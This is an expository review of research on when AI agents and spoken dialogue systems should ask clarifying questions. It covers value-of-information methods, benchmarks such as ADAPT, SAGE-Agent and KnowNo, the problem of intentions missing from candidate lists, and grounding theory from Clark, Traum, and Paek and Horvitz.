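FETCH-POMDP was surprisingly more accurate than the robot that always asked, even though more questions should remove more doubt. Whitney and colleagues found that each answer gave the speech recogniser another chance to make a mistake, such as hearing "yes" as "hand". However, the accuracy gap appeared in the crowded layout and was not statistically significant there. The gain in speed is firmer evidence, but it came mostly from the spread-out layout, where the robot that always asked had to ask a question even when the answer was obvious. The trial shows that unnecessary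 questions waste time, but not that FETCH-POMDP would beat a simple threshold that let the robot skip the first question.

### The same calculation with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the rule to agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before each turn, the agent goes through these steps:

1. The model assigns a probability to every candidate for what is true, such as each of 15 diseases.
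2. For each of a few yes/no or multiple-choice questions, the model predicts what the user would answer if each candidate were the true one.
3. The model revises its probabilities after each imagined answer, and the agent calculates the expected utility of the best action.
4. The agent averages over the answers, subtracts the value of acting now and the price of the question, and asks the best question if the result is positive. Otherwise it acts.

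Dong and colleagues set the stakes, while the model supplies the probabilities and the imagined answers. In a version of Twenty Questions, the agent earned 1 point for correctly identifying one of 100 animals. In another domain, it earned 10 points for correctly diagnosing a patient. When each question deducted 0.05 points, a question about the animal was worth asking if the agent expected it to raise the chance of a correct guess by more than five percentage points. A question about the patient only had to raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than half a percentage point.

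Two dialogues from Dong and colleagues show the effect. In the animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and guessed correctly, while a 90% threshold would have kept it asking until the seventeenth. In the medical case, the 90% threshold would have stopped it at the ninth question with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The agent instead continued to the thirteenth and changed its diagnosis to constipation. The researchers chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases are weak evidence of how often the rule helps.

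The other two domains were choosing flights, where the agent had to work out a user's preferences from five earlier choices, and online shopping with details removed from the request. Dong and colleagues compared their method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and using confidence thresholds. They tuned the fixed numbers and thresholds by trying several values.

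The method's largest gain was 1.36 points, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and medical games at a penalty of 0.05 per question. It scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative, which always asked five questions. The published scores match a total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20 points. Dong and colleagues place this gain in "high-cost settings", but 0.05 was the middle of the five penalties they tried. At 0.10, the method scored 1.38, while a confidence threshold of 0.5 scored 2.28. At 0.20, the method scored −0.96, worse than never asking. An agent with accurate estimates would have stopped asking at that penalty, so the method probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

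The size of the best result is also uncertain. For the same model, games and price, another table in the paper gives the method 4.05 points and its best rival 3.79, a lead of only 0.26. The results for GPT-4.1 are stronger. At a price of 0.05, the method scored 9.07, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions and 7.84 for the best threshold.

### When the best number of questions is zero

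Dong and colleagues look for the best question in a particular conversation. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study how many questions a system should ask users in general before it produces something for them, such as an email or a holiday plan. In their mathematical model, a user has a yes-or-no preference about each of *n* features. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each of a user's preferences has some chance of differing from their group's. The system asks about *k* features and guesses the rest. The user's utility is *n* − *k* − *B*, where *B* is the number of wrong guesses, so each question lowers utility by as much as a wrong guess does.

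A question is worth asking only if the answer helps the system guess other features. Suppose there are ten features and two groups of equal size. If everyone follows their group exactly, one answer reveals all ten preferences, and the user's utility is 9. Guessing without a question gives an average of 5. If individual preferences are unrelated to the group's, one question gives an average of 4.5, so it is better not to ask. Park and colleagues prove that both cases occur for any number of features above two when the groups are equal.

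When groups are unequal in size, maximising average utility can serve the smaller group badly. Suppose there are three features, nine in ten users belong to the larger group, and everyone follows their group. If the system guesses that every user belongs to the larger group, users in that group get a utility of 3 and the others get 0, for an average of 2.7. If it asks one question, everyone gets 2. Asking nothing therefore maximises the average, but it leaves a tenth of users with every feature wrong. With 30 features, asking is better on average because it raises utility from 27 to 29.

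Park and colleagues also tested the idea on the sushi preferences of 5,000 people. The system tried to predict which of ten kinds each person ranked in their top two, and each question subtracted the value of 0.3 correct predictions from its utility. Average utility was highest with four questions. As the researchers gave more weight to the people who did worst, the best number rose to nine and then ten. In the theoretical model, a strong enough aversion to inequality can bring the best number back to zero, because each question's penalty is so large that asking about everything leaves every user with no utility.

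The model assumes that the distribution of preferences is known and that every user minds a question equally. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, but the problem with relying on averages doesn't depend on them. An agent that decides whether to ask based on what most people mean will tend to skip the question for the users who most need it.

### More than one question, and more than one decision

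The sushi data also show a weakness in Dong and colleagues' procedure. Their agent looks one question ahead, as if it had to act immediately after the answer. With the sushi data, average utility did not rise until the third question. An agent that judged the first question by its immediate benefit would have asked nothing and missed the gain from asking four.

Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task about scheduling shared rides. For an agent that knew only the written records, a 25-minute limit on each ride did not change the best plan. Once the agent knew the other hidden facts, not knowing about the limit could reduce the plan's value by 14.1%. By contrast, the possible loss from not knowing vehicle 1's early return time fell from 35.3% at the start to 0.7% once the agent knew everything else. The value of an answer depends on what the agent already knows, so an agent that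 looks only one question ahead may stop asking too early.

FETCH-POMDP and the agents that Dong and colleagues tested also each made only one final decision. In FETCH-POMDP, the robot picked an item and the interaction ended. An agent on a long task makes many decisions, and each action it takes on a wrong assumption can make a later answer from the user less useful.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a clarification loses value as an agent works. They used 84 tasks that each lacked a detail and supplied it at a set point, whether or not the agent would have asked. In tasks that used online tools, agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts 80% of the time with complete instructions, and 40% of the time when the goal was missing and never supplied. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised the rate to 78%. Supplying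 it 30% of the way through raised the rate only to 50%, and by 70% it no longer helped.

Other details stayed useful for longer. When agents lacked a data source, learning it halfway through still helped slightly, probably because they could find some of the information by exploring. In code repair, learning a missing constraint helped even 90% of the way through. Some of these groups had only a few tasks, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the steep fall in usefulness for goals makes sense, since the goal affects almost every later action.

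On a long task, the benefits and drawbacks of a question therefore depend on when the agent asks it. The agent has to compare asking now with asking later, when it may know more but have more work to redo. Sometimes it does better to act first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that a question often adds nothing when the action is a draft that the user can easily correct.

### Nobody hands an agent a reward table

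All these calculations start from numbers that somebody supplied. Whitney and colleagues started with the number of seconds each action took, then adjusted the rewards in simulations and a pilot study until the robot was fast and accurate. In Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently*, Rosen explains that asking a question takes time and that a mistake can take longer. Handing over the wrong spoon and asking an unnecessary question could therefore both be measured in seconds.

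A lost report and an unnecessary question have no such unit. The loss depends on whether a backup exists, who needs the report and why, and the agent may know none of this. The harm from a question is also uncertain, because it includes more than the time the user spends answering. In the experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the result and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it contained an error.

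Rough estimates of the stakes are still better than none, though critics can fairly conclude that an agent's value-of-information score is less exact than it looks. The formula for two candidates supports this. If a mistake is 100 times as bad as a question, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 99%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, whenever its confidence is below 99.9%. A designer who doesn't know which ratio is right can still see that the agent should ask unless it is almost certain. If a mistake is less than twice as bad as a question, the agent should never ask, because its doubt about the likelier of two candidates can't exceed 50%. Exact numbers matter mainly between these extremes, and even there, a small error near the threshold does little harm because asking and acting have almost the same value.

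Dong and colleagues' detailed results allow a partial test. They ran their agent with an assumed question cost of 0.01 and again with 0.05, then scored both sets of runs at both costs. In half the scores, the agent is therefore wrong about the cost by a factor of five. For a single task, this is equivalent to being wrong about the stakes by the same factor, since the decision depends only on the ratio of the question's cost to the stakes. Each cell below gives the score for an agent that assumed the correct cost, then for one that assumed the wrong cost, then for the confidence threshold that did best at the correct cost.

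| | Question costs 0.01 | Question costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Games, GPT-4.1 | 14.14 / 13.97 / 11.49 | 9.07 / 9.10 / 7.84 |
| Games, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.38 / 6.01 / 5.38 | 4.05 / 3.68 / 2.21 |
| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.35 / 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.28 / 0.17 |
| Flights, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 / 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.23 / 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.60 / 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.49 / 0.53 |
| Shopping, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 / 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.48 / 0.51 |

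Even with the wrong cost assigned to a question, the agent beat the best threshold in all eight comparisons on games and flights. It lost all four on shopping, by 0.01 to 0.04. The best threshold was picked with hindsight, which a designer would not normally have. These results are good evidence that the method tolerates a rough estimate of the cost. But the agent still correctly weighted a diagnosis ten times as heavily as an animal, and the test doesn't show what would happen if it confused a harmless action with a disastrous one.

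Designers can guard against that confusion with broad categories of actions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, has a category for irreversible actions with substantial financial, reputational, medical or legal consequences. An agent passes if it declines or asks for confirmation first. Sorting actions this way requires some knowledge of what each tool does, but no estimate of a particular file's value.

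Telling a model the stakes is not enough to make it act on them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a stated penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models hardly changed how often they declined across penalties from 0.1 to 100, even when instructed to use their confidence to decide. Unlike asking, declining brings no new information, but both require the model to weigh its doubt against the consequences of being wrong.

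Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the models by applying the threshold formula to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's average, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.537 to −0.087. So the program around the model should compare the stakes, at least for models like these, which newer ones have since replaced.

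All ten scores were still below zero, which is what a model would have scored by declining every question. Because the penalties and the formula were exact, the remaining losses came from the models' overconfidence. Overconfidence is a more serious problem for value of information than the missing reward table. High stakes push the threshold towards 99% or beyond, and an agent with a stated confidence of 99% that is right only 90% of the time will go ahead when it should ask. For an action such as deleting the only copy of a report, a designer would do better to require confirmation regardless of the agent's stated confidence, and to use the calculation only for mistakes the user can tolerate.

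## What depended on being able to list everything

Belief states and value-of-information scores both depend on lists of the goals a user might have, the actions the system can take, and the answers a question might get. A coding agent given a vague instruction has none of these lists, and each missing list causes a different problem.

### Goals, actions and answers

Bayes' rule only moves probability among the goals on the list. A goal that is not on the list has a prior probability of zero and, as Williams puts it, enough evidence can overcome any prior probability except zero. Suppose a user who types "clean up the old reports" wants the reports' layout tidied. If the list contains only ways of deleting reports, the system will keep dividing probability among deletions whatever the user says.

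The planner can only choose from its list of actions, so a correct belief about what the user wants may not be enough if the right action is missing. For example, an agent may be certain that the user wants the reports out of the way but recoverable. If it can only delete them or leave them alone, neither action does what the user wants, and asking more questions won't add one that does.

The belief update and the value of a question both use the probability of each listed answer, so a reply outside the list makes both unreliable.

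Callers said things that were not on the system's list even in very narrow conversations. Williams reports that in commercial telephone systems at AT&T, callers answering a yes/no question kept to the words the system could recognise 92.3% of the time. The system understood 99.8% of those replies, so nearly all its errors came from callers who said something else, such as "Yes and I'm leaving tomorrow", or who spoke to a colleague in the room. After the open question "How may I help you?", only 86.8% of replies were on the list.

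### How small the lists had to be

Roy and colleagues built a smaller dialogue model to find out how much an exact plan would gain. It had 7 states and covered only the time and the weather. The exact solver earned the most reward but took 729 seconds to plan, compared with 0.7 seconds for the approximate method they had to use for Flo's 13 states.

Everyday tasks have far more states. Williams describes a toy system for booking travel between three cities, which allows only six trips, but the model must also record which of 9 stages the conversation has reached, which of 18 things the user has just said, and whether this is the first turn. Multiplying these possibilities gives 1,944 states.

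With four slots of 1,000 values each, there are 10<sup>12</sup> possible goals and about as many things the user might say. A naive belief update goes through every combination of old goal, new goal, old utterance and new utterance. That takes about 10<sup>48</sup> steps per turn, more than any computer could complete.

### How the field scaled up by 2010

One remedy was to treat the slots as independent, so that the system keeps four lists of 1,000 probabilities instead of one list of 10<sup>12</sup>. But this loses the connections between slots, which often matter. Certain first names tend to go with certain surnames, and certain businesses with certain places.

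Partitioning keeps the connections. The system begins with one group that contains every possible goal, and splits it only when the recogniser outputs something that separates the members. Williams's example is a telephone directory. When the recogniser outputs "Jason", the group splits into people called Jason and everyone else. If it then outputs "Williams", both groups split, making four. If there are too many groups, the system merges the unlikely ones and adds their probabilities.

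In Williams's worked example, the system already gives "Jason" a fairly high probability when the recogniser returns two possible surnames, Wilson at 0.6 and Williams at 0.1. The system still ranks Jason Williams highest, at 0.62, because its prior probability for Jason Williams was ten times that for Jason Wilson. If it had treated the first-name and surname slots as independent, it would have chosen Jason Wilson, because Williams is only five times as probable as Wilson across the whole directory, which is not quite enough to outweigh the recogniser's six-to-one ratio for Wilson.

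Partitions also had a drawback, since they relied on the user's goal staying mostly fixed. In 2010, no method could handle changes of goal, connections between slots and any number of values at once.

Even with a manageable belief, the planner had too many actions to choose from. A system that gives the weather for *N* cities can ask which city the caller wants, confirm any of the *N* cities, or submit any of them and read out the forecast. That makes 1 + 2*N* actions, or 2,001 for 1,000 cities. Confirming a city that the system rates as unlikely is rarely useful, so designers reduced the choice to three summary actions: ask, confirm the most likely city, or submit the most likely city. The planner chose one based on a few features of the belief, such as the probability of the top city, and the program then filled in the name.

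Williams reported that systems using these methods could handle a practically unlimited number of states, actions and observations. The models of 2000 were tiny because of the planning methods of the time, and better methods removed that limit. But a designer still had to decide that a directory entry consists of a first name and a surname, or that a trip has an origin, a destination and a time. Partitions split goals by these slots, and a system can only confirm a value if it has a slot for it.

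### New words, fixed roles

A later robot shows that much could be left open as long as the roles in a task were fixed. *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that could go somewhere, take an object to a person, or move an object from one place to another. Every task had five roles: the action, the object, the recipient, the starting place and the destination. For each role, the robot kept a probability for every known room, person or object that might fill it.

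After each answer to a clarification question, the robot averaged each of these probabilities with the value that the answer suggested. If it gave Bob's office a probability of 0.2 as the destination and the latest answer suggested 0.8, the new probability was 0.5. This is cruder than Bayes' rule, but with it a single misunderstood answer could not eliminate a candidate. The robot chose questions from a fixed table according to which roles it was unsure of, and it acted once the user had confirmed every role.

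The vocabulary was open, so the robot could learn new words by asking about them. When an experimenter asked for "a rattling container", the robot did not know the word "rattling". It asked whether this was a property of objects, then asked the experimenter to show it objects that the word did and did not describe. It matched these objects to the sounds a robot had recorded while handling them, and later fetched a suitable container from another room. In training conversations with online workers, the system learned 25 new concepts of this kind.

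Workers said they would be more willing to use the trained version. They rated it 3.76 out of 7 on average for navigation, against 3.09 for the untrained version, and the other two tasks showed similar gains. The evidence that it understood people better is weaker. It did not ask significantly fewer questions, and on average only 9.5% of workers got an object moved as instructed.

The robot could learn what "rattling" meant, but it could not learn a sixth role or an object that was missing from its records. A robot had handled all 32 objects in advance, and Thomason and colleagues name this closed world as one of their assumptions. The older methods needed a designer to list the slots, though the list did not have to be short. For a request like "clean up the old reports", nobody has listed the slots in advance. They might include which reports count as old, whether to delete or archive them,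 and whether anyone still needs a copy.

### Multiple choice with a guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, which used a language model to help robots decide when to ask. The model wrote a list of several possible next actions on the spot, as a multiple-choice question with an extra entry for an option not listed, and then gave each entry a probability.

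Ren and colleagues did not trust these probabilities, so they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs a set of past tasks with known right answers. Suppose there are 99 such tasks and the designer will accept an error rate of 15%. The method finds a cut-off, say 0.2, that the right option's probability reached in at least 85 of the 99 tasks. On a new task, the robot keeps every option that scores 0.2 or more. It acts if one option is left and asks the person to choose if there are several.

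The options the robot keeps will then include the right one at least 85% of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are. A worse model leads to longer lists and more questions. The 85% is an average over tasks, and it holds only if the new tasks come from the same mixture as the old ones.

Some later robots relied more on the language model's judgement. *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes one called CLARA, in which a model sorts commands into clear ones and ones that are ambiguous or impossible, and asks about the ambiguous ones. The paper's own robot fetches things for people who say "Bring me that" and point. It ranks every object on its map by the person's words and gestures, then passes the top five to GPT-4o, which either names one or asks a question. This robot still uses a shortlist, but without a guarantee that the right object is on it.

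### Tool parameters as slots

For an agent that works through software tools, somebody has in fact written a list of slots, though for a different purpose. Every tool comes with a schema, which gives its name, its parameters, the values each parameter can take, and which parameters it requires. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use these schemas to bring back much of the older method. Their system, SAGE-Agent, works as follows:

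1. A language model proposes possible tool calls. It fills in the parameters it can and marks the rest as unknown.
2. The system gives each parameter a certainty. This is 1 if the model has filled it in, 1/*n* if it is unknown and has *n* possible values, and 0.0001 if it is unknown and its values are unlimited. Multiplying these gives the certainty of the whole call.
3. The model proposes questions about particular parameters. The system calculates how much each would raise the certainty of the best call, and subtracts a penalty for returning to a parameter it has already asked about.
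4. The system asks the best question if the gain is large enough, and uses the answer to narrow the possible values. Otherwise it makes the best call.

Multiplying the certainties treats the parameters as independent, as the earlier slot methods did. It also gives every wrong call the same weight, regardless of the stakes.

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on simulated requests involving documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, it got 59.7% of tool calls right and asked 1.4 questions per task. An ordinary agent that could ask questions got 42.9% right and asked 2.7 per task. With explicit schema information in its prompt, the ordinary agent got 55.7% right but still asked 2.6. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from showing the model the list, while the calculation mainly reduced the number of questions. SAGE-Agent still asked about one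 needless question per task when the request was complete.

The test suited the method because the missing information always belonged in one of a tool's parameters. Suri and colleagues made the ambiguous document requests by taking successful tool calls and hiding up to three of their parameter values. The other ambiguous requests came from a benchmark of tool calls and also lacked parameters.

The certainty scores have a further weakness. The method separates doubt about the request from the model's own uncertainty, as Suri and colleagues say it does, only if the model leaves a parameter blank when the user hasn't specified it. Suppose a deletion tool has two parameters, a file and a choice between the recycle bin and permanent removal, and the user types "delete the old one". If the model leaves both parameters blank, the certainty is 0.0001 × 0.5, and the system has good reason to ask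 about the file. If the model guesses the March report and proposes no other file, that parameter counts as certain and the score rises to 0.5. The system can then ask only whether to delete the March report permanently.

### Intentions in plain language

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues dispense with schemas. Their system REVOIR, from September 2026, has a language model write out possible intentions as ordinary sentences. In its question-answering version, it goes through these steps at each turn:

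1. The model writes up to five hypotheses about what the user wants, and can keep or drop those from the previous turn.
2. The model scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The system rescales the scores so that they add up to one.
3. The model drafts an answer, and another prompt rates how well it would serve each hypothesis. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
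4. The model writes five possible questions. As in Dong and colleagues' method, it imagines the user's reply to each one under every hypothesis. The average value of the answers it would then draft, less the burden of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
5. If the user can correct a wrong answer, the system adds the expected benefit of a second attempt to the value of answering now.
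6. REVOIR asks its best question if that has the higher value. Otherwise it answers.

Here, all three lists are samples from a language model. The sample of replies matters least, because the model can score any reply the user actually gives. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who evaded one question in five with remarks such as "I don't remember exactly", which REVOIR's forecasts did not allow for. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods they compared when the first answer was final. However, such remarks reveal nothing about what the user wants, so they are easier to handle than a reply that changes the request.

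The larger test was ADAPT, a text simulation in which an agent prepares breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of those preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All the methods below used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
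| Reflection-DPO, a policy trained to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR's best version satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against about 44% for the trained policy, and asked about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before starting to cook and the other methods could ask at any time. The 56% is the fairer figure, because the 59% is for familiar users, whose own preferences were among the examples in REVOIR's prompt.

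When each hypothesis was a complete profile of a user and the prompt held no examples, REVOIR did no better than a simple agent that reasons before it acts, which scored about 36%. When REVOIR tracked a separate probability for each preference, it gained about 16 points. These separate preferences work like the independent slots in older systems, except that the language model writes them for each task. A language model may therefore be able to replace the designer's list of slots, at least for breakfast, where most of what people care about is easy to guess.

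REVOIR also changed its behaviour when users could correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on ambiguous factual questions, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and varied how many words per message it did not count as effort for the user to read and write. When a simulated user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked about half as many questions at all seven settings. At the setting with the most uncounted words, the number fell from 5.6 to 2.6. The user stepped in less often at six of the seven settings, even counting corrections, and the answers were slightly more accurate at all seven. With corrections allowed, a comparison method that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold asked more questions, rising from 3.9 to 9.9.

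Letting the user correct a wrong first attempt is better than asking when the mistake does little harm and can be fixed in a sentence. This applies to factual answers, but deleting the only copy of a file is harmful and can't be fixed so easily. An assistant can also answer a factual question without choosing between its possible meanings. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. When it was allowed some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, though the scoring did not penalise length. An agent told to "delete the old one" cannot cover two readings in this way without deleting both files.

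### When the true intention is not on the list

Suppose again that the user who types "clean up the old reports" wants the layout of the March report tidied. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that the user wants the March report deleted or the April one deleted, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It asks which report the user means. The user truthfully answers "March", and the probability the agent gives to deleting the March report rises to 1. Before it asked, the agent might have held back because it was unsure, but now it is certain that it should delete a report the user wants to keep.

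Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a theorem that appears to rule this out. If an agent always picks the best of a fixed set of actions, learning an answer cannot lower its expected reward, leaving aside the burden of the question. The proof assumes that each reply is as likely as the agent's belief predicts. This assumption fails when the user's intention is missing from the list, because the agent's belief doesn't account for the intention behind the replies. Given its belief, the agent should still expect that learning the answer won't lower its reward, but in practice it may.

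The agent cannot detect the problem from its probabilities, because they only compare the hypotheses with one another. If REVOIR's model scores five hypotheses 8, 1, 1, 0 and 0 out of 10, the leading hypothesis gets a weight of 0.8. It gets the same weight if nothing fits and the scores are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Bayes' rule loses the same information when it divides by the overall probability of the report, which is small when the report is unlikely under every listed goal. A designer could have the agent check the raw scores before rescaling, but this would help only after the user had said something that conflicted with the whole list, which "March" does not.

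The error also affects REVOIR's forecast of corrections. In the question-answering version, it calculates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of its leading hypothesis. At a weight of 0.8, that chance comes out as one in five, but a user whose intention is missing from the list would want to correct it every time. REVOIR does write new hypotheses after each message, so the right one could be added after the user complains that they only wanted the layout tidied, which is soon enough for a draft.

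SAGE-Agent fails differently. Suri and colleagues prove that a call's certainty reaches 1 exactly when all its parameters have values, and that the questioning ends in a finite time on average. Both results hold even when the model has misread the request. Once the model has filled in every parameter of the deletion tool, further questions have no value. SAGE-Agent can ask about an error that a call returns, but a tool that deletes the wrong file usually reports success.

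KnowNo comes closest to dealing with the problem, because its list includes the option "an option not listed". The model still has to give that option enough probability for the robot to keep it. And since the guarantee is an average, the failures can all occur on the same kind of task. If the right action is missing from the model's suggestions in 10% of tasks, a robot with an 85% guarantee could get every one of those wrong and still meet the guarantee. If such tasks become more common than they were in the calibration set, the guarantee no longer holds.

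In at least one real setting, the right object was often missing from the robot's candidates. Oyama and colleagues tested their robot on 90 requests in a mock home with 114 mapped objects, and it could ask one question per request. The right object was outside the final top five in 19 cases, 11 of which came from the 30 requests that said only "Bring me that". The robot chose wrongly 42 times, so missing candidates account for nearly half of its failures. Without the question, the right object would have been missing about 26 times.

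The question helped because the robot kept the other 109 objects as candidates. After the user's answer, it ranked the whole map again, so an object from outside the shortlist could move up. Older speech systems similarly kept a remainder of probability for options outside their top guesses. In one of Williams's examples, a recogniser that knows 100 cities gives Austin 0.7 and Boston 0.1. The other 98 share the remaining 0.2, or about 0.002 each, and any of them can still rank first if later evidence supports it. Sampled intentions have no such remainder, because nobody can count the other things a user might mean.

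A designer can still reserve some probability for "something else", and can estimate how much by counting how often the true intention behind past requests was missing from the model's hypotheses. If it was missing 5% of the time, the agent should not claim more than 95% confidence in any reading of a new request. When a mistake is 100 times as bad as a question, the agent needs 99% confidence to act without asking, so it would have to check with the user every time.

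The check must also let the user reject every option on the list. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the user wants a report deleted, when the user wants the layout tidied. If it asks "March or April?", the user can answer truthfully without revealing the mistake. If it asks "Shall I delete the March report?", the user will say no.

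## Common ground: how each side knows it was understood

If the agent asks "Shall I delete the March report?" and the user says no, both learn that the agent had misunderstood. A "yes" is harder to interpret, because the user may have considered the question or may just have wanted to continue. Researchers who study grounding examine what people accept as evidence that they have been understood, and how much evidence they need before they move on.

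### Presentation and acceptance

Saying something does not always add it to the common ground, although many theories of conversation assume that it does. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) gives an example in which Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear, may think Ann means Diane, or may think that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob then have different ideas of what they both know, and the differences can grow as they build on those ideas.

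In their account, adding to common ground takes two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. The process is complete when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". In one recorded conversation, a man asks how much Norman gets off. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again and replies "oh, only Friday and Monday", which shows that he took the question to be about days off. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have known that something was wrong.

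Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Continued attention, such as steady eye contact.
2. A relevant next turn, such as an answer to the question.
3. An acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh".
4. A demonstration, in which the listener shows what they took the speaker to mean, perhaps by paraphrasing it.
5. A display, in which the listener repeats the speaker's words.

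The other person could mishear an acceptance too, so the checking could in principle go on for ever. It stops because each round needs weaker evidence than the last. For example, one speaker gives a book's number as "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says thank you.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, add that how much evidence of understanding people want depends on their purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, but few people would repeat gossip back. Two people in the same conversation can also want different amounts. A father teaching his five-year-old son a game may keep checking long after the son is satisfied.

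Two people in conversation also try to keep down their combined work, from presentation to acceptance. Clark and Brennan call this the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why a speaker may say something incomplete and let the listener help to finish it. So it is sensible to type "clean up the old reports" to a colleague who will ask if the meaning isn't clear, but risky to type it to a recipient who will guess.

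The effort depends on the medium. A nod in person takes almost no work and interrupts nobody, but a typed "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt the other person. Changing speakers by email is a little like starting the conversation again, so writers revise a message before sending it rather than rely on the reader to ask about anything unclear. In a typed conversation with an agent, as in email, both sides can reread earlier messages. But a language model can write a page in seconds, and the user still has to read it. Only the agent saves effort, so an agent that applied the principle would write much less than it could.

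### Where understanding can fail

Clark and Schaefer distinguish between a listener who didn't notice the utterance, one who noticed it but missed the words, and one who heard the words but didn't understand them. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) uses four levels, and the last concerns what the speaker wants the speaker and listener to do together. The last column of the table below adds examples for a coding agent.

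| Level | What has to happen | Failure with a speech system | Failure with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | The listener attends to the speaker | The system acts on a remark to someone else in the room | The agent never reads a correction that the user typed while it was working |
| Signal | The listener identifies the words | The recogniser turns "next slide please" into "next slide Luiz" | Rare with typed text, apart from typing errors |
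| Intention | The listener works out what the speaker means | The system picks the wrong goal | The agent picks the wrong "old" report |
| Conversation | The listener takes up the activity the speaker proposes | The system offers a service to someone who is only chatting | The user asks whether the old reports could go, wanting advice, and the agent deletes them |

These four levels are the same for every task, so a designer can list the ways an agent might fail to understand users even without being able to list what those users might want.

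A program also has to keep track, at each moment, of what the two sides have settled. Traum argues in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* that the two-phase account is little help with this, because nobody can tell that a presentation is complete until something else happens. For example, if a speaker says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges", these are two contributions if the listener says "ok" in between and one if the listener doesn't.

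Traum's alternative labels each utterance, as it comes, with one or more of seven grounding acts: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request a repair, request an acknowledgement, and cancel. These acts change the state of each piece of content. After "Move the boxcar to Corning", the instruction needs an acknowledgement. "Ok" makes it grounded, while "Move what?" means the first speaker must repair it. Either speaker can reopen grounded content with a later repair, so "grounded" is only the program's current best guess. Traum admits that treating everything as either grounded or ungrounded is too simple.

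### Choosing a repair

Paek and Horvitz treat grounding as a decision under uncertainty. Quartet, their design for spoken dialogue systems, estimates the probability that all is well and the probability of a failure at each of the four levels. It draws on the speech recogniser, a parser, a camera that tracks whether the user is facing the machine, and the history of the conversation. It then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

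Expected utility of *a* = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> P(*g*) × U(*a*, *g*)

Here *g* is one of the five states of understanding, and U is how good the action would be in that state. The full version also allows for the chance that the user isn't dealing with the system.

Suppose that asking the user to repeat a request is worth 8 after a signal failure and 2 after an intention failure, while asking the user to confirm the system's best guess is worth 3 after a signal failure and 8 after an intention failure. If the probability of a signal failure is 0.6 and that of an intention failure is 0.4, asking for a repeat has the higher expected value, 5.6 compared with 5.0. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, asking for confirmation has the higher expected value, 7.0 compared with 3.2.

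One of their prototypes worked as a receptionist. A visitor said he had a friend on the third floor and asked whether to call the friend or have the receptionist fetch him. The speech recogniser garbled this, and the most likely goal, asking for directions, reached a probability of only about one half. The visitor was looking at the camera, so inattention was not the problem. The system said that it might not have heard properly and asked him to repeat the request. A visitor who hears this reply knows to speak more clearly rather than rephrase.

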